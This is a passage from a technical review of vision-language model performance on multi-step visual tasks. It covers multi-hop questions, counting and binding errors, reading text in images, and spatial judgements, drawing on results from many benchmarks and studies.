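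The drop in accuracy on questions with four or more hops may be partly due to the type of question. The stadium question is sequential, since each answer leads to the next step. Other questions are parallel and ask the model to look up several entities separately and then combine the results, for example to find the country where most of several cat breeds originated. The group with four or more hops and the group with four or more entities are almost certainly the same questions, because both contain 4,306 questions and every model has the same score on both. Most of the available scores also match those for parallel questions about four entities. With all the evidence supplied, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 59.5% on sequential questions with three hops but only 45.0% on these parallel questions. Tallying results for four entities may be hard regardless of the number of hops.

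Without the supporting sentences, accuracy no longer fell steadily as the number of hops rose. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 47.9% on single-hop questions, 29.5% at two hops, 34.2% at three and 29.2% at four or more. The older Qwen2-VL-7B improved from 17.6% at two hops to 24.3% at four or more. Ma and colleagues attribute this to clues in the text. Longer questions can require more steps, but they also tend to name more entities, and a model can use learned facts about those entities without recognising anything in the picture. Models given only the question still scored 15.6% on average, against 24.5% with the picture.

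### One visual attribute or several

*VisRes Bench* (Malagurski Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) varies the number of visual attributes a model must track. The puzzles show a three-by-three grid of photographs with one missing, and the model picks the missing photograph from four options. In single-attribute puzzles, one attribute follows a rule, such as the number of objects rising from one to three along each row. In multi-attribute puzzles, two or three attributes follow rules at once.

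GPT-5's average accuracy fell from about 50% on single-attribute puzzles to 34% on multi-attribute ones. Gemini 2.5 fell from 62% to 34%, while GPT-4o stayed near the chance level of 25% on both. Combining attributes may not explain all of GPT-5's drop, because it was already poor at judging orientation. When asked about a single cell of the grid, it named the colour correctly 97.6% of the time and the number of objects 94.2%, but the direction an object faced only 49.6%. Half of the multi-attribute tasks involve orientation, and apart from lucky guesses, a model cannot solve those more often than it reads orientation correctly.

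The number of attributes predicts little within the multi-attribute puzzles themselves. These are averages of three tasks each.

| Model | Two attributes | Three attributes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 22% | 45% |

Both models did better on tasks with three attributes than on tasks with two, but the two groups differ in more than the number of attributes. Orientation appears in two of the three tasks with two attributes and in one of the tasks with three. The groups also use different kinds of rules, and only the two-attribute group includes tasks where one attribute determines another, such as a certain colour always going with a certain number of objects.

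Malagurski Törtei and colleagues then removed vision by describing each cell in words, such as "3 blue globes". GPT-5 rose to 85.0% on single-attribute puzzles and 66.0% on multi-attribute ones, 32 to 35 points higher than with pictures, and the researchers conclude that reading the pictures is the main bottleneck. Difficulty reading the pictures explains the low scores better than the drop between levels, because GPT-5 still scored 19 points lower on multi-attribute puzzles in text. The older GPT-4.1 scored higher in text on multi-attribute puzzles (57.8%) than on single-attribute ones (43.6%), so even without pictures, the particular rules can matter more than the number of attributes.

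### Longer questions that were no harder

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, de Oliveira et al., 2026) compared 385 single-hop questions, which involve one spatial relation, with 509 multi-hop questions, which chain several. The questions come from GQA, an existing set of questions about photographs, and nearly all have a yes-or-no answer. Across nine models, accuracy averaged 79.1% on single-hop questions and 81.0% on multi-hop ones.

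| Model | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on similar questions | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 83.1% | 83.1% |

For any one model, the standard error on the difference is about 2.7 points, so most of these changes could be due to chance, but a large fall would have shown up. A score of 79.1% on yes-or-no questions corresponds to solving 58% and guessing the rest. If a multi-hop question required two such judgements and they failed independently, the models would solve 34% and score about 67% with guesses included, which is 14 points below their actual score.

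Sousa and colleagues take the result as evidence that models have more trouble perceiving individual relations than combining them. That alone would not explain why accuracy did not fall, since two difficult relations should still be harder than one. Many of the longer questions can probably be answered without checking every relation they mention. One asks whether any kittens are to the right of some bread that is to the right of a knife. The photograph contains no kittens, so a model can answer "no" without locating the bread or the knife. A judge model also rated the written reasoning as poorly supported by the picture for 19% to 58% of correct answers, depending on the model tested.

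Another shortcut is to always answer "yes", which would score 63%. Sousa and colleagues also ranked the candidate questions by the length of their formal description and kept the 1,000 longest before further filtering. Their single-hop questions are therefore more complicated than usual, which makes them less different from the multi-hop ones.

*CrossModalQA* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports another exception. Its 1,863 questions require facts from Wikipedia articles and details from images, with 3.5 hops on average. Given all the necessary articles and images, GPT-4o did worse on three-hop questions than on two-hop or four-hop ones. The researchers suggest that question type is responsible, because questions of the hardest type tend to have three hops.

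| What the question requires | GPT-4o with all the evidence |
|---|---|
| Recognise several things and find what they share | 82.9% |
| Recognise something, then look up a fact | 77.3% |
| Recognise something, follow a fact to something else, then inspect its image | 70.1% |
| Follow facts to something, then inspect its image | 64.2% |
| Check a whole set of images for a visible property | 29.2% |

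An example of the last type is "Among Brassica plant species, which ones have yellow flowers?" An answer counts as correct only if it lists all the right species and no wrong ones, so the product model applies to the items in the list. With five species and 80% accuracy on each, a vision-language model would get the full list right a third of the time. With partial credit, GPT-4o scored 56.6% on this type, almost twice its exact score.

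A question's hop count does not reflect how many pieces of evidence the model must examine. Cai and colleagues represent the evidence for each question as a network and count the links between the answer and the piece of evidence farthest from it. Ten photographs of flowers at the same distance from the answer therefore add no more hops than one, although each extra photograph gives the model another chance to make a mistake. A long chain with one object at each step may be easier than a short one with ten objects at the end.

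Accuracy also depends on what information the model is given. GPT-4o did slightly better on the third and fourth types in the table when it received only the images, without the articles. The image identified what the model was supposed to deduce from the text, so part of the chain was unnecessary.

### Adding skills to the same kind of question

A fairer comparison keeps most of the task fixed and adds a skill. Wu and colleagues come close to this with TextVQA, a test where every question requires reading text in an image and has the same answer format. They sort the questions by *k*-value, the number of skills that each one needs from a list of ten:

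- recognising colours and shapes;
- recognising objects, actions and text, counting, and judging the layout of a scene;
- judging how objects stand relative to one another, how they interact, and what kind of place the picture shows.

LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly answered 46.4% of the questions that needed only text reading, 45.6% of those that needed one more skill and 39.8% of those that needed two more. Adding the first skill therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points. The last figure is the least certain because only 2.2% of the questions need three skills. The model's main weakness was reading the text, since it failed on more than half of the questions that needed nothing else. The comparison holds only text reading constant, while the added skills and the pictures vary from question to question.

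Training provides a more direct test of whether a model can learn to combine skills. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions about existing training images, using one to three randomly chosen skills per question, and then check that each question really needed those skills. Writing questions that needed several skills proved difficult. Among rejected questions meant to combine three skills, two-thirds failed because they did not properly require all three. The question about the kittens also needed fewer skills than intended.

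The original training set, LLaVA-665K, consists mostly of simple questions, with an average *k*-value of 1.95. The new questions average 2.89. The researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 32,000 of these and 33,000 original examples. Averaged over eight tests, the model reached 100.2% of the performance of the same model trained on all 665,000 original examples. Training on a random sample of the original data of the same size gave 95.4%. Compared with training on the full original set, the score rose from 29.2 to 31.7 on MM-Vet, which tests combined skills, but fell from 60.9 to 55.3 on CV-Bench, which tests counting, distance and spatial relations.

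Some of the benefit could have come from Gemini's writing rather than from combining more skills. To check this, Wu and colleagues generated a second set with the same mix of skills and *k*-values as the original data. With 49,000 training examples each, the random sample reached 96.3% of full performance, the matched set 97.6% and the set with higher *k*-values 98.8%. About half of the improvement therefore came from questions that combined more skills.

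The results by *k*-value fit this explanation. Wu and colleagues used MMStar, a test of visual understanding, to compare models trained on generated questions meant to require one to three skills with models trained on questions meant to require only one. The figures are relative changes in accuracy.

| Skills the test question needs | Change from training on combined skills |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5% |
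| 2 | +3.6% |
| 3 | +22.7% |
| 4 | +33.5% |

After training, accuracy on single-skill questions fell slightly, while the gain on other questions grew with the number of skills they required. This suggests that the model learned something about using skills together, rather than just becoming more reliable at each one. Simple questions were still useful in training, since a mixture of questions needing one to three skills worked better on average than only questions designed to need three. However, LLaVA-1.5-7B is an old model, and we cannot tell from these experiments how much a current model would gain from the same training.

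## Finding and counting objects

Annotators usually record counting as one skill, but a model has to repeat it for every object in the picture, as in the earlier question about sixty birds on a wire.

### What a correct count requires

To answer the OWLViz question "How many umbrellas have 3 or more colors?", a model has to find every umbrella in the image, separate it from its neighbours, check whether it has at least three colours, and count each match once. An error at any step can change the answer.

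| Step | Possible error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Overlooking a multicoloured umbrella half hidden behind a bus | 1 |
| Separate | Merging a red-and-white umbrella with the blue-and-white one beside it, which gives one umbrella with three colours | 3 |
| Match | Taking the shaded side of a red-and-white umbrella for a third colour | 3 |
| Count once | Returning to a multicoloured umbrella that is already in the total | 3 |

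Errors can also cancel out, so a correct total doesn't prove that the model counted correctly. A model that overlooks one of two multicoloured umbrellas and counts the other twice still answers 2.

The product formula from the previous section also applies to counting, with objects in place of skills. If errors are independent and never cancel out, a model that handles each object correctly with probability *q* counts *n* objects exactly with probability *q*ⁿ. At 99% per object, the probability of an exact count is 90% for ten objects and 55% for the sixty birds.

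### Keeping each object's features together

To decide that an umbrella has three colours, the model must link those colours to the umbrella and not to the coat below it. Psychologists call this binding. Binding is a problem for any system that reuses the same internal features, such as "green" or "triangle", for every object in view, because it can mix up the features of different objects. People also make this mistake when they have to answer at a glance, and may report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle.

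Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for such errors. These models are now old, and the results are mainly of historical interest. In one experiment, the models had to say whether a picture contained a target among 4 to 50 other shapes. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model was always right, however many circles there were. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects grew. Crowding alone can't explain the drop, because the easy pictures were just as crowded.

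The models also counted sets of 1 to 20 shapes. Accuracy was very high for about one to five objects and fell sharply from six onwards, close to the four to six objects that people can judge without counting one by one. The models did best when every shape had its own colour and form, and worst when all the shapes were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But the prompt told the models to describe each object before giving the total, so varied shapes may have helped partly because "the blue star" is easier to keep track of in a written list than one of twelve identical circles.

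A third experiment gives more direct evidence of binding errors. The models described scenes of roughly 8 to 15 objects, and the researchers varied the number of easily confused sets of three objects. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a set, because a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made the most errors when scenes contained many of these sets.

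Splitting a picture into several images, each with fewer objects, often helped. In a task about matching pairs of shapes, GPT-4V listed all the features correctly in 85% of cases with a single image and 100% with separate ones, and its accuracy in choosing the matching pair rose from 91% to 99%. Gemini Ultra 1.5 listed all the features correctly either way, but it chose the right one of two pairs only 56% of the time with a single image and 60% with separate ones, so its main difficulty was apparently comparing the pairs.

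*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined the internal processing of a newer open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, during a visual search. The model's attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the result, went mainly to objects that shared a feature with the target. Interference is a well-supported explanation, at least for this model.

### Looking at one object after another

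People avoid most binding errors by looking at objects one at a time. Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* that VLMs do badly on simple visual tasks because they can't process objects this way. The researchers used human response times to measure how much serial processing a task needs, and compared them with the average accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL.

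| Task | What makes it harder | Correlation between human time and model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Find the odd one out among six geometric figures | More elements in the figure's definition | −0.73 |
| Count one to eight irregular shapes | More shapes, overlap, shared colour | −0.97 |
| Decide whether two letters match or are mirror images | A larger angle between them | −0.88 |

The models did worse where people took longer. These correlations between model performance and human response time are strong partly because they compare averages. The correlation for rotation, for example, covers only angles up to 90°. People may also take longer for reasons other than having to look at more things in turn, such as edges that are hard to see.

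The counting results show more clearly where the difficulty lies. The reasoning models in the table are o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

| Shapes | People | Models answering directly | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, same colour | 98.7% | 85.0% | 95.6% |
| Separate, different colours | 98.5% | 91.3% | 99.7% |
| Overlapping, same colour | 69.9% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| Overlapping, different colours | 71.8% | 61.7% | 72.1% |

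Budny and colleagues write that people stayed accurate across conditions, but people scored almost 30 points lower when the shapes overlapped. The reasoning models matched people except on overlapping shapes of one colour, where the models scored 26 points lower. That gap seems to come from difficulty telling the shapes apart, since the same models had little trouble counting separate ones.

Tools gave a similar result. On pictures of eight shapes, o3 with image tools counted separate shapes perfectly but got only 10% of the overlapping, same-coloured pictures right, while people got 74% right. Cropping can isolate a shape that stands apart from the others, but it can't separate two that overlap. The gains from reasoning and tools are weaker evidence for the researchers' hypothesis than the researchers believe. They regard the gains as causal evidence, but the reasoning models were different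 and mostly newer models, which may also see better.

### Keeping one's place along a path

Some questions require counting in a particular order, such as finding the ninth icon in a toolbar. Tozaki and Miyamori (2026), in *OrdinalBench*, asked models to name the *N*th object along a path, with *N* as high as 300. The pictures range in difficulty from loops of 5, 10 or 20 objects to mazes in which a written rule determines every turn. All the objects are easy to identify, so most errors should come from following the path and keeping count.

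Some questions also require the model to skip objects. For example, it may have to count every third object around a loop of five. The starting object is counted first, so the fourth one counted is nine places further around the loop, which is the object just before the start.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the most accurate model on flat loops, at 32.8%, compared with 11.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 scored 15.6% on loops but had the best score on mazes, 11.0%, where guessing would give 2.5%. Skipping was especially difficult, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 42.6% when it moved one object at a time to 11.8% when it moved two.

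Many models also did worse on loops when *N* was larger than the number of objects. They could have avoided most of the extra counting, since the 300th object in a loop of twenty is the 20th. However, the test required models to list every object they counted in a fixed format, with up to 300 entries, which discourages this shortcut. The scores therefore also reflect how well models produce long, exact lists. Tozaki and Miyamori did not test the newest models, so we can't tell how many of these failures remain.

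### Counting, reading and grids as pictures fill up

*The Percept-V Challenge* (Ghosh, Goswami and colleagues, 2025) studies crowding more cleanly by keeping each task fixed and adding objects. It tests models on 30 simple tasks with computer-drawn pictures, each in sizes from 1 to 20. Size usually means the number of objects, but in some tasks it means grid size or the number of steps. Accuracy fell sharply with size in tasks that involved counting or reading text. It stayed fairly steady on grids, particularly for reasoning models, and GPT-5-mini scored 100% on three of the seven grid tasks. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this may be because models see many grids in training. A grid also gives each object a fixed place, which should make it harder to skip one or count it twice.

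Counting was not always the harder case, as average scores on the 13 tasks with counting and the 17 without it show.

| Model | With counting | Without counting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 47.7% | 60.9% |
| o4-mini | 43.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.9% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 23.6% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.9% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 5.7% | 7.0% |

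Gemma 4, an open model from Google, made no errors when counting circles and other shapes, even when there were 20. Qwen2.5-VL-7B also did better on tasks that involved counting than on those that didn't, but only because it did so badly on the latter.

Gemma 4 still got only 5.5% right on a task that asks which colours are present, and no other model did better. In a separate study, 16 college students got 90% of a sample of these questions right. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that models confuse similar colours, such as turquoise and blue, even though the prompt includes a legend. The same confusion would cause errors in the matching step of the umbrella question.

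Low image resolution doesn't explain the low scores. Doubling the width and height of the images raised GPT-5-mini's average across skills only from 54.8% to 55.6%, while halving them lowered it to 41.2%. Training on similar images helped far more, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 18.1% to as much as 84.3%. But that training barely changed its scores on two tests with real images, so the model may mostly have learned the particular tasks.

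### How far current models can count

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models in October 2026. For each model, they estimated the largest number of black dots it could count correctly at least 80% of the time. They also tested the models on two sets of photographs, PixMo-Count with 2 to 10 objects and FSC-147 with 8 to 80. The table gives results for five of the models when they answered with a single number.

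| Model | Dots counted reliably | 2–10 objects in photographs | 8–80 objects in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 150 | 88.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 150 | 92.2% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 74.4% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini | 7 | 66.7% | 12% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 | 58.9% | 14% |

The best models no longer show the sharp fall in accuracy after five objects, at least with plain dots, but some current models still do. By the *q*ⁿ formula, a model needs to handle 96.9% of individual dots correctly to get an exact count of seven dots 80% of the time, and 99.85% to do the same with 150. A fairly small improvement per object can therefore look like a huge jump in counting ability.

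Part of the improvement probably comes from reasoning that users don't see. Even when it returned only a number, Gemini 3.7 Flash typically generated about 480 tokens of hidden reasoning, and more than 3,000 for 150 dots. Turning hidden reasoning off cut GPT-5 mini's range from seven dots to two. All the reasoning models ran at a low effort setting, so they might count better at a higher one.

Photographs are harder, and the two Gemini models fell to about 20% with more than 60 objects. Deng, Qiao and Wan (2026), in *HoloCount*, compared different sources of difficulty. These are the scores of one open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B:

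| What the model must count | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary objects, up to 20 | 90.7% |
| Objects of a given colour | 87.1% |
| Objects that heavily overlap or hide one another | 65.0% |
| Very small objects | 60.4% |
| Densely packed symbols | 5.0% |

Matching a colour lowered scores only slightly, while finding and separating the objects lowered them much more. This comparison is rough because the pictures differ between rows. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the dense symbols, giving the exact count in 49% of cases and coming within 5% of it in 79%.

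Some newer models have weaknesses that older ones lack. When asked to count objects that were not in the picture, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Gemini did better on pictures that contradicted common knowledge, such as one of a lobster with one claw. Its score of 73.6% on these was the highest of any model that Deng and colleagues tested.

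Matching becomes much harder when a picture mixes many similar kinds of object. *WeVisOne-VL* (2026) presents a model that counts matching objects by drawing a box around each one. The model gave the exact count on 89.6% of the PixMo-Count test questions but on only 40.4% of those in MixCount, which requires finer distinctions between mixed objects.

### Whether marking each object helps

People often point at objects to keep count, and a model can do something similar by marking each one. *Agent Skills Should Go Beyond Text* (Xu, An et al., 2026) tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on CountBenchQA, a benchmark for counting objects in photographs. The model scored 94.2% when it answered directly and 93.0% with written counting instructions. It scored 97.1% when it also placed a point on every object and looked at the marked picture. This halved the share of wrong answers compared with answering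 directly, but the baseline was already high and the experiment covered only one model.

Jia and colleagues found much less benefit across their nine models. Each model could place numbered marks on the picture, look at the result and add more. On photographs with 2 to 10 objects, four models scored higher with marks, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain, from 65.6% to 78.9%, was clearly more than chance. No model improved reliably on the crowded photographs. When counting dots, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 36% to 50%, while GPT-5 mini dropped from 48% to 18%.

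Inaccurate marking explains some of the losses. In a picture whose shorter side is 1,000 pixels, GPT-5 mini's marks typically landed 40 pixels from the object, far enough to fall on a neighbouring object. Gemini 3.7 Flash's marks were within about 2 pixels, but it didn't gain from marking either, so accurate pointing isn't enough to make marking useful.

The marks also show which objects a model missed. On crowded photographs, Flash-Lite left 38 of every 100 objects unmarked but marked only about 4 twice. It may have found some of the unmarked objects but put their marks in the wrong place. Still, leaving objects out affected its totals far more than double counting did.

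Jia and colleagues had models place one mark at a time and look at the picture again after each one. This hardly changed Flash-Lite's accuracy and cost 12 to 15 times as much. Flash-Lite placed fewer marks where there was no object, but it often stopped before reaching the end. These results suggest that models don't fail mainly because they can't look at one object after another.

A model may also give the wrong number when its visual features contain the right one, because it decodes the count incorrectly when producing its answer. Jia and colleagues cite two other studies, *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) and *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026), as evidence that this can happen. Marks on the picture would not necessarily fix this error.

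### When one object appears twice

Counting each object once is especially difficult when the picture shows it more than once. If a cat sits in front of a mirror, two cats are visible but only one is in the room. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) collected 546 photographs with mirrors or glass and wrote roughly seven questions for each kind of object, such as how many cats are visible, how many cats there really are, and how many appear both directly and in a reflection. Five people answered every question.

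| | Average error, visible appearances | Average error, real objects | All questions about an object type correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6% | 0.8% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 20.1% | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.9% | 37.7% | 3.4% |

Errors are percentages of the true count, capped at 100%. Both models were off by at least a fifth even when they only had to count what was visible, and the error grew when they also had to match reflections to objects. The last column understates the models' accuracy on single questions, because one mistake makes the whole set count as wrong. With seven questions per set and independent errors, Gemini's 13.4% corresponds to about 75% accuracy on individual questions, and the human score corresponds to more than 99%.

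Higher resolution barely helped with complete sets. Qwen3.8-27B got 7.4% of them right whether images were limited to 1,024 or 4,096 pixels on the longer side. Asking all the questions about an object type together raised its score to 24.0%. The other questions may have acted as hints, since a question about cats that appear both directly and in a mirror implies that one cat can be visible twice.

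A model that counts correctly may still get the next question wrong. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), training a 27-billion-parameter model to count by colour in 3D objects raised its share of fully correct counts from 3.0% to 68.6%. For the objects it counted correctly, the model answered a further question correctly 99.4% of the time when given the counts as text, but only 40.8% of the time when it had to answer directly from the picture.

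## Reading text and judging spatial relations

In OWLViz, annotators listed reading text and judging spatial relations more often than any skill except detecting objects. Current models read text well but are much worse at judging spatial relations. The two skills overlap because a model often has to work out where a piece of text is before using it.

### What reading involves

Suppose a user photographs a bus timetable and asks, "When does the first bus after nine leave Mill Road?" The model has to read the digits, find the row for Mill Road and compare its times with nine o'clock. It might misread 9:08 as 9:03, take 9:12 from the row below, or read the row correctly and still answer 8:53.

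Vision-language models have recognised clear, separate characters without difficulty for some time. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reports that GPT-4o already did very well on opticians' eye charts. Models are less reliable at locating the right text. In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) gave models a grid of coloured shapes, each with a label naming another shape. The model had to start at one shape, follow the labels for two to four steps and name the colour of the last shape. Only o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did clearly better than guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time. The person who tried the task made no mistakes.

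Poor character recognition can't explain these results. o4-mini and two small open models each read the top-left label correctly in 20 out of 20 images. In one response, o4-mini transcribed every label in the grid correctly but invented the corresponding shapes and colours. In the responses that Berman and Deng inspected, all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes came from confusing a shape with a similar one nearby. After a wrong turn, a label referred to a shape that wasn't in the grid about 30% of the time, but no model responded by backtracking.

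### How misreadings arise

Small text loses legibility first when software shrinks an image. Under the lower of Claude's two size limits, a house-number digit 25 pixels wide in a photograph 3,840 pixels wide shrinks to about 9 pixels, and a 3 then differs from an 8 by only a pixel or two. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) turned written exam questions into images and found that most models kept their accuracy at half the original resolution but lost it quickly below that.

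Blur has a similar effect, since it closes the gaps that distinguish a 3 from an 8 or a 5 from a 6, and enlarging the picture doesn't restore them. In dense layouts, the model may take a price from the wrong line or join words from neighbouring columns even when the characters are legible. In the Percept-V tests, reading accuracy also fell as pictures became more crowded.

The language model inside a VLM favours likely sequences of characters. This helps it fill in a smudged letter in an ordinary word like "restaurant", but it may also misread an unusual spelling, such as a shop called "Koffee", as the more common "Coffee". Context helps little with house numbers and prices, because almost any digit is plausible.

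A nearly perfect transcript can still contain an error that makes the final answer wrong. When Sun and colleagues had two models transcribe text in a handwriting font, the models got 0.5% to 1.7% of characters wrong. If errors are independent, a ten-digit phone number would be fully correct 95% of the time at the lower rate and 84% at the higher one. Across models and tasks, the share of misread words was only weakly correlated with accuracy (*r* = 0.163). Sun and colleagues suggest that a few critical characters, such as a minus sign, may matter more than the overall quality of the transcript.

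A misreading is hard to notice once it is used in a search. If the OWLViz agent that searched for businesses near East 13th Avenue had read "18th" instead, it could have found real shops on the wrong street, with nothing in the results to reveal the mistake. A misspelt street name is often less harmful because search engines correct spelling, unless the misspelling is also a real street name.

### Reasoning about the text

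Older benchmarks such as DocVQA and TextVQA mostly require models to find and copy text, as *Beyond Blind Compliance* (2026) notes. High scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model handles later steps. In *Reasoning-OCR* (2025), InternVL2.5-8B scored 47.8% on questions that required reasoning about text, compared with 93.0% on DocVQA.

*OCR-Reasoning Benchmark* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,069 questions whose answers rarely appear in the image, such as which of several offers is the best value. The best VLM answered 46.8% correctly. Given the words from each image but not the image itself, the text-only model o3-mini scored 33.3% overall and 17.4% on questions about spatial layout, so the words alone are a poor substitute for the image.

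Scores have since risen a good deal, at least on a similar test. In *OCR-MetaReasoning Benchmark*, Li, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 18 models on 1,500 questions about receipts, forms, charts, notices and posters. Answers with several parts could earn partial credit.

| Type of question | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | Average of 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables and charts | 96.0 | 92.3 | 83.3 |
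| Notices and policies | 93.0 | 90.8 | 81.3 |
| Forms and certificates | 91.7 | 90.0 | 82.0 |
| Receipts and invoices | 89.7 | 87.5 | 80.0 |
| Layout of posters and web pages | 76.2 | 77.6 | 66.9 |
| All | 89.3 | 87.7 | 78.7 |

On a sample of 300 questions, Gemini scored 90.5 and the majority answer of a group of PhD students scored 96.0. A majority vote removes many individual mistakes, so the gap between Gemini and a single careful person may be smaller than 5.5 points.

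The researchers then varied what five of the models received for the same 300 questions.

| Input | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question only | 16.5 |
| Question and a transcript of the text | 71.5 |
| Question and a transcript that preserves layout | 74.4 |
| Question and image | 80.7 |
| Question, image and a transcript from separate OCR software | 81.3 |

Adding a transcript to the image raised scores by only 0.6 points, so recognising characters was rarely the main problem. Removing the image lowered them by 9.2 points, and a transcript that preserved the layout recovered only about a third of the loss. The models averaged lower on questions that required applying a printed rule, such as checking an invoice against a stated tax rate, than on questions that required inferring a pattern from examples (73.6 versus 82.5).

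Some models read a problem in an image correctly but answer without working it out. Sun and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B school arithmetic problems as ordinary text and as pictures of the same text. It solved 93.6% of the text problems but only 30.7% of the pictured ones. Its answers averaged 617 characters for text problems and 32 for pictured ones, too short for much working. When the model first transcribed each picture and then solved the problem from its transcript, it got 94.8% right.

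The model could therefore already read the digits. Sun and colleagues then trained it to give the same worked solutions for pictures that it gave for text, without changing the vision encoder, and its score on pictures rose to 92.7%. GPT-5.2 did about as well on pictures (96.5%) as on text (95.8%). Transcribing the pictures first lowered its score to 68.2%, so separating reading from reasoning does not help every model.

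All these tests assume that the image contains the information needed to answer the question. *Beyond Blind Compliance* introduces a test of whether models notice when it doesn't, for example when a necessary number is missing. Agents that don't notice may invent a number and search for it.

### What a flat image leaves out

"Spatial relations" covers several different judgements, and some need much more information than others.

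| Judgement | What the model needs |
|---|---|
| Left or right, above or below, as the viewer sees it | Positions in the picture |
| Nearer or farther | The distance from the camera to each object |
| Larger or smaller, and whether one thing fits in another | Distances and sizes in the picture |
| Another person's left or right | That person's position and the direction they face |
| Where a wire or path leads | Its whole course, including crossings |

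Depth is ambiguous because a camera flattens the scene. An object of height *H* at distance *Z* has a height in the picture of about

*h* = *fH*/*Z*,

where *f* depends on the lens. A litter bin one metre tall at five metres and a skip two metres tall at ten metres therefore take up the same height in the picture. Measuring pixels can't tell them apart.

People resolve much of this ambiguity with other cues. A nearer object can hide part of a farther one. On flat ground, the base of a more distant object appears closer to the horizon. Parallel kerbs appear to converge and paving looks finer with distance. Most people also know roughly how tall familiar objects such as bins are. In a real street, they can compare the views from their two eyes or step sideways, but neither helps with a single photograph.

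Whether a sofa will fit through a door depends on the ratio of their true sizes, which is *h*₁*Z*₁/(*h*₂*Z*₂), where *h* is an object's size in the image and *Z* is its distance from the camera. If a model overestimates the sofa's distance by 20% and gets the door's distance right, its estimate of the sofa's size relative to the door will be 20% too large. Cropping the picture enlarges the sofa on screen but gives the model no new measurement of distance.

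Tests that combine many kinds of question can hide this weakness. *Understanding Depth and Height Perception in Large Visual Language Models* (2025) points out that many benchmarks don't specifically test depth and height. *SPHERE* (2024) tested distance and viewpoint and found large deficits in the models of that time. *SpatiaLab* (2026) has 1,400 questions on topics including depth, size, orientation and navigation. The best model on its open-ended questions, GPT-5-mini, scored 40.9%, while people scored 64.9%. The human score is low enough to suggest that some questions are hard for anyone or that the scoring is strict.

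### Left and right in different words

Telling left from right from the viewer's position requires no information about depth, yet older models struggled even with this. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested models on sets of photographs in which only the spatial relation changed, such as a dog under a table and the same dog on top of it. A version of the model BLIP that came close to human scores on a general test got only 56% right. The researchers also found that a popular collection of captioned training images contained little reliable information about spatial relations; people rarely mention in a caption which object is on the left.

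Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition*, tested whether such judgements survive a change of wording. Their dataset, TableTest, contains computer-made pictures of objects side by side on a table. With 64 objects there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs, and the researchers used a picture of every one. Each of the three models could identify at least 96% of the objects when shown alone. These are six of the eight tasks:

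| Task | InstructBLIP | Llama 3.2 11B | Idefics2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether a statement is true | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| Pick a true statement from four | 16% | 86% | 84% |
| Pick a false statement from four | 38% | 44% | 43% |
| Say whether A is to the left or right of B | 51% | 98% | 85% |
| Name both objects in "The … is to the left of the …", or the same with "right" | 36% | 26% | 39% |
| Supply "left" or "right" in "A is to the … of B" | 52% | 74% | 84% |

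In the third task, two of the four statements were always false, so guessing would score 50%, but every model scored lower. Llama 3.2's scores ranged from 26% to 98% when it was tested on essentially one fact about each picture. Given a written description instead of the picture, it named both objects correctly 96% of the time, so it could do the underlying task.

Logically equivalent wordings also changed the answers. The three models averaged 89% when asked whether the left-hand object was "to the left of, or to the right of" the other, but 66% when the question offered "right" before "left". InstructBLIP supplied the correct word 92% of the time when the sentence began with the left-hand object, but only 12% when it began with the right-hand one. A model that always wrote "left" would score 100% and 0%, so InstructBLIP's overall 52% probably reflects a tendency to write "left" more than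 an ability to locate the objects on the table.

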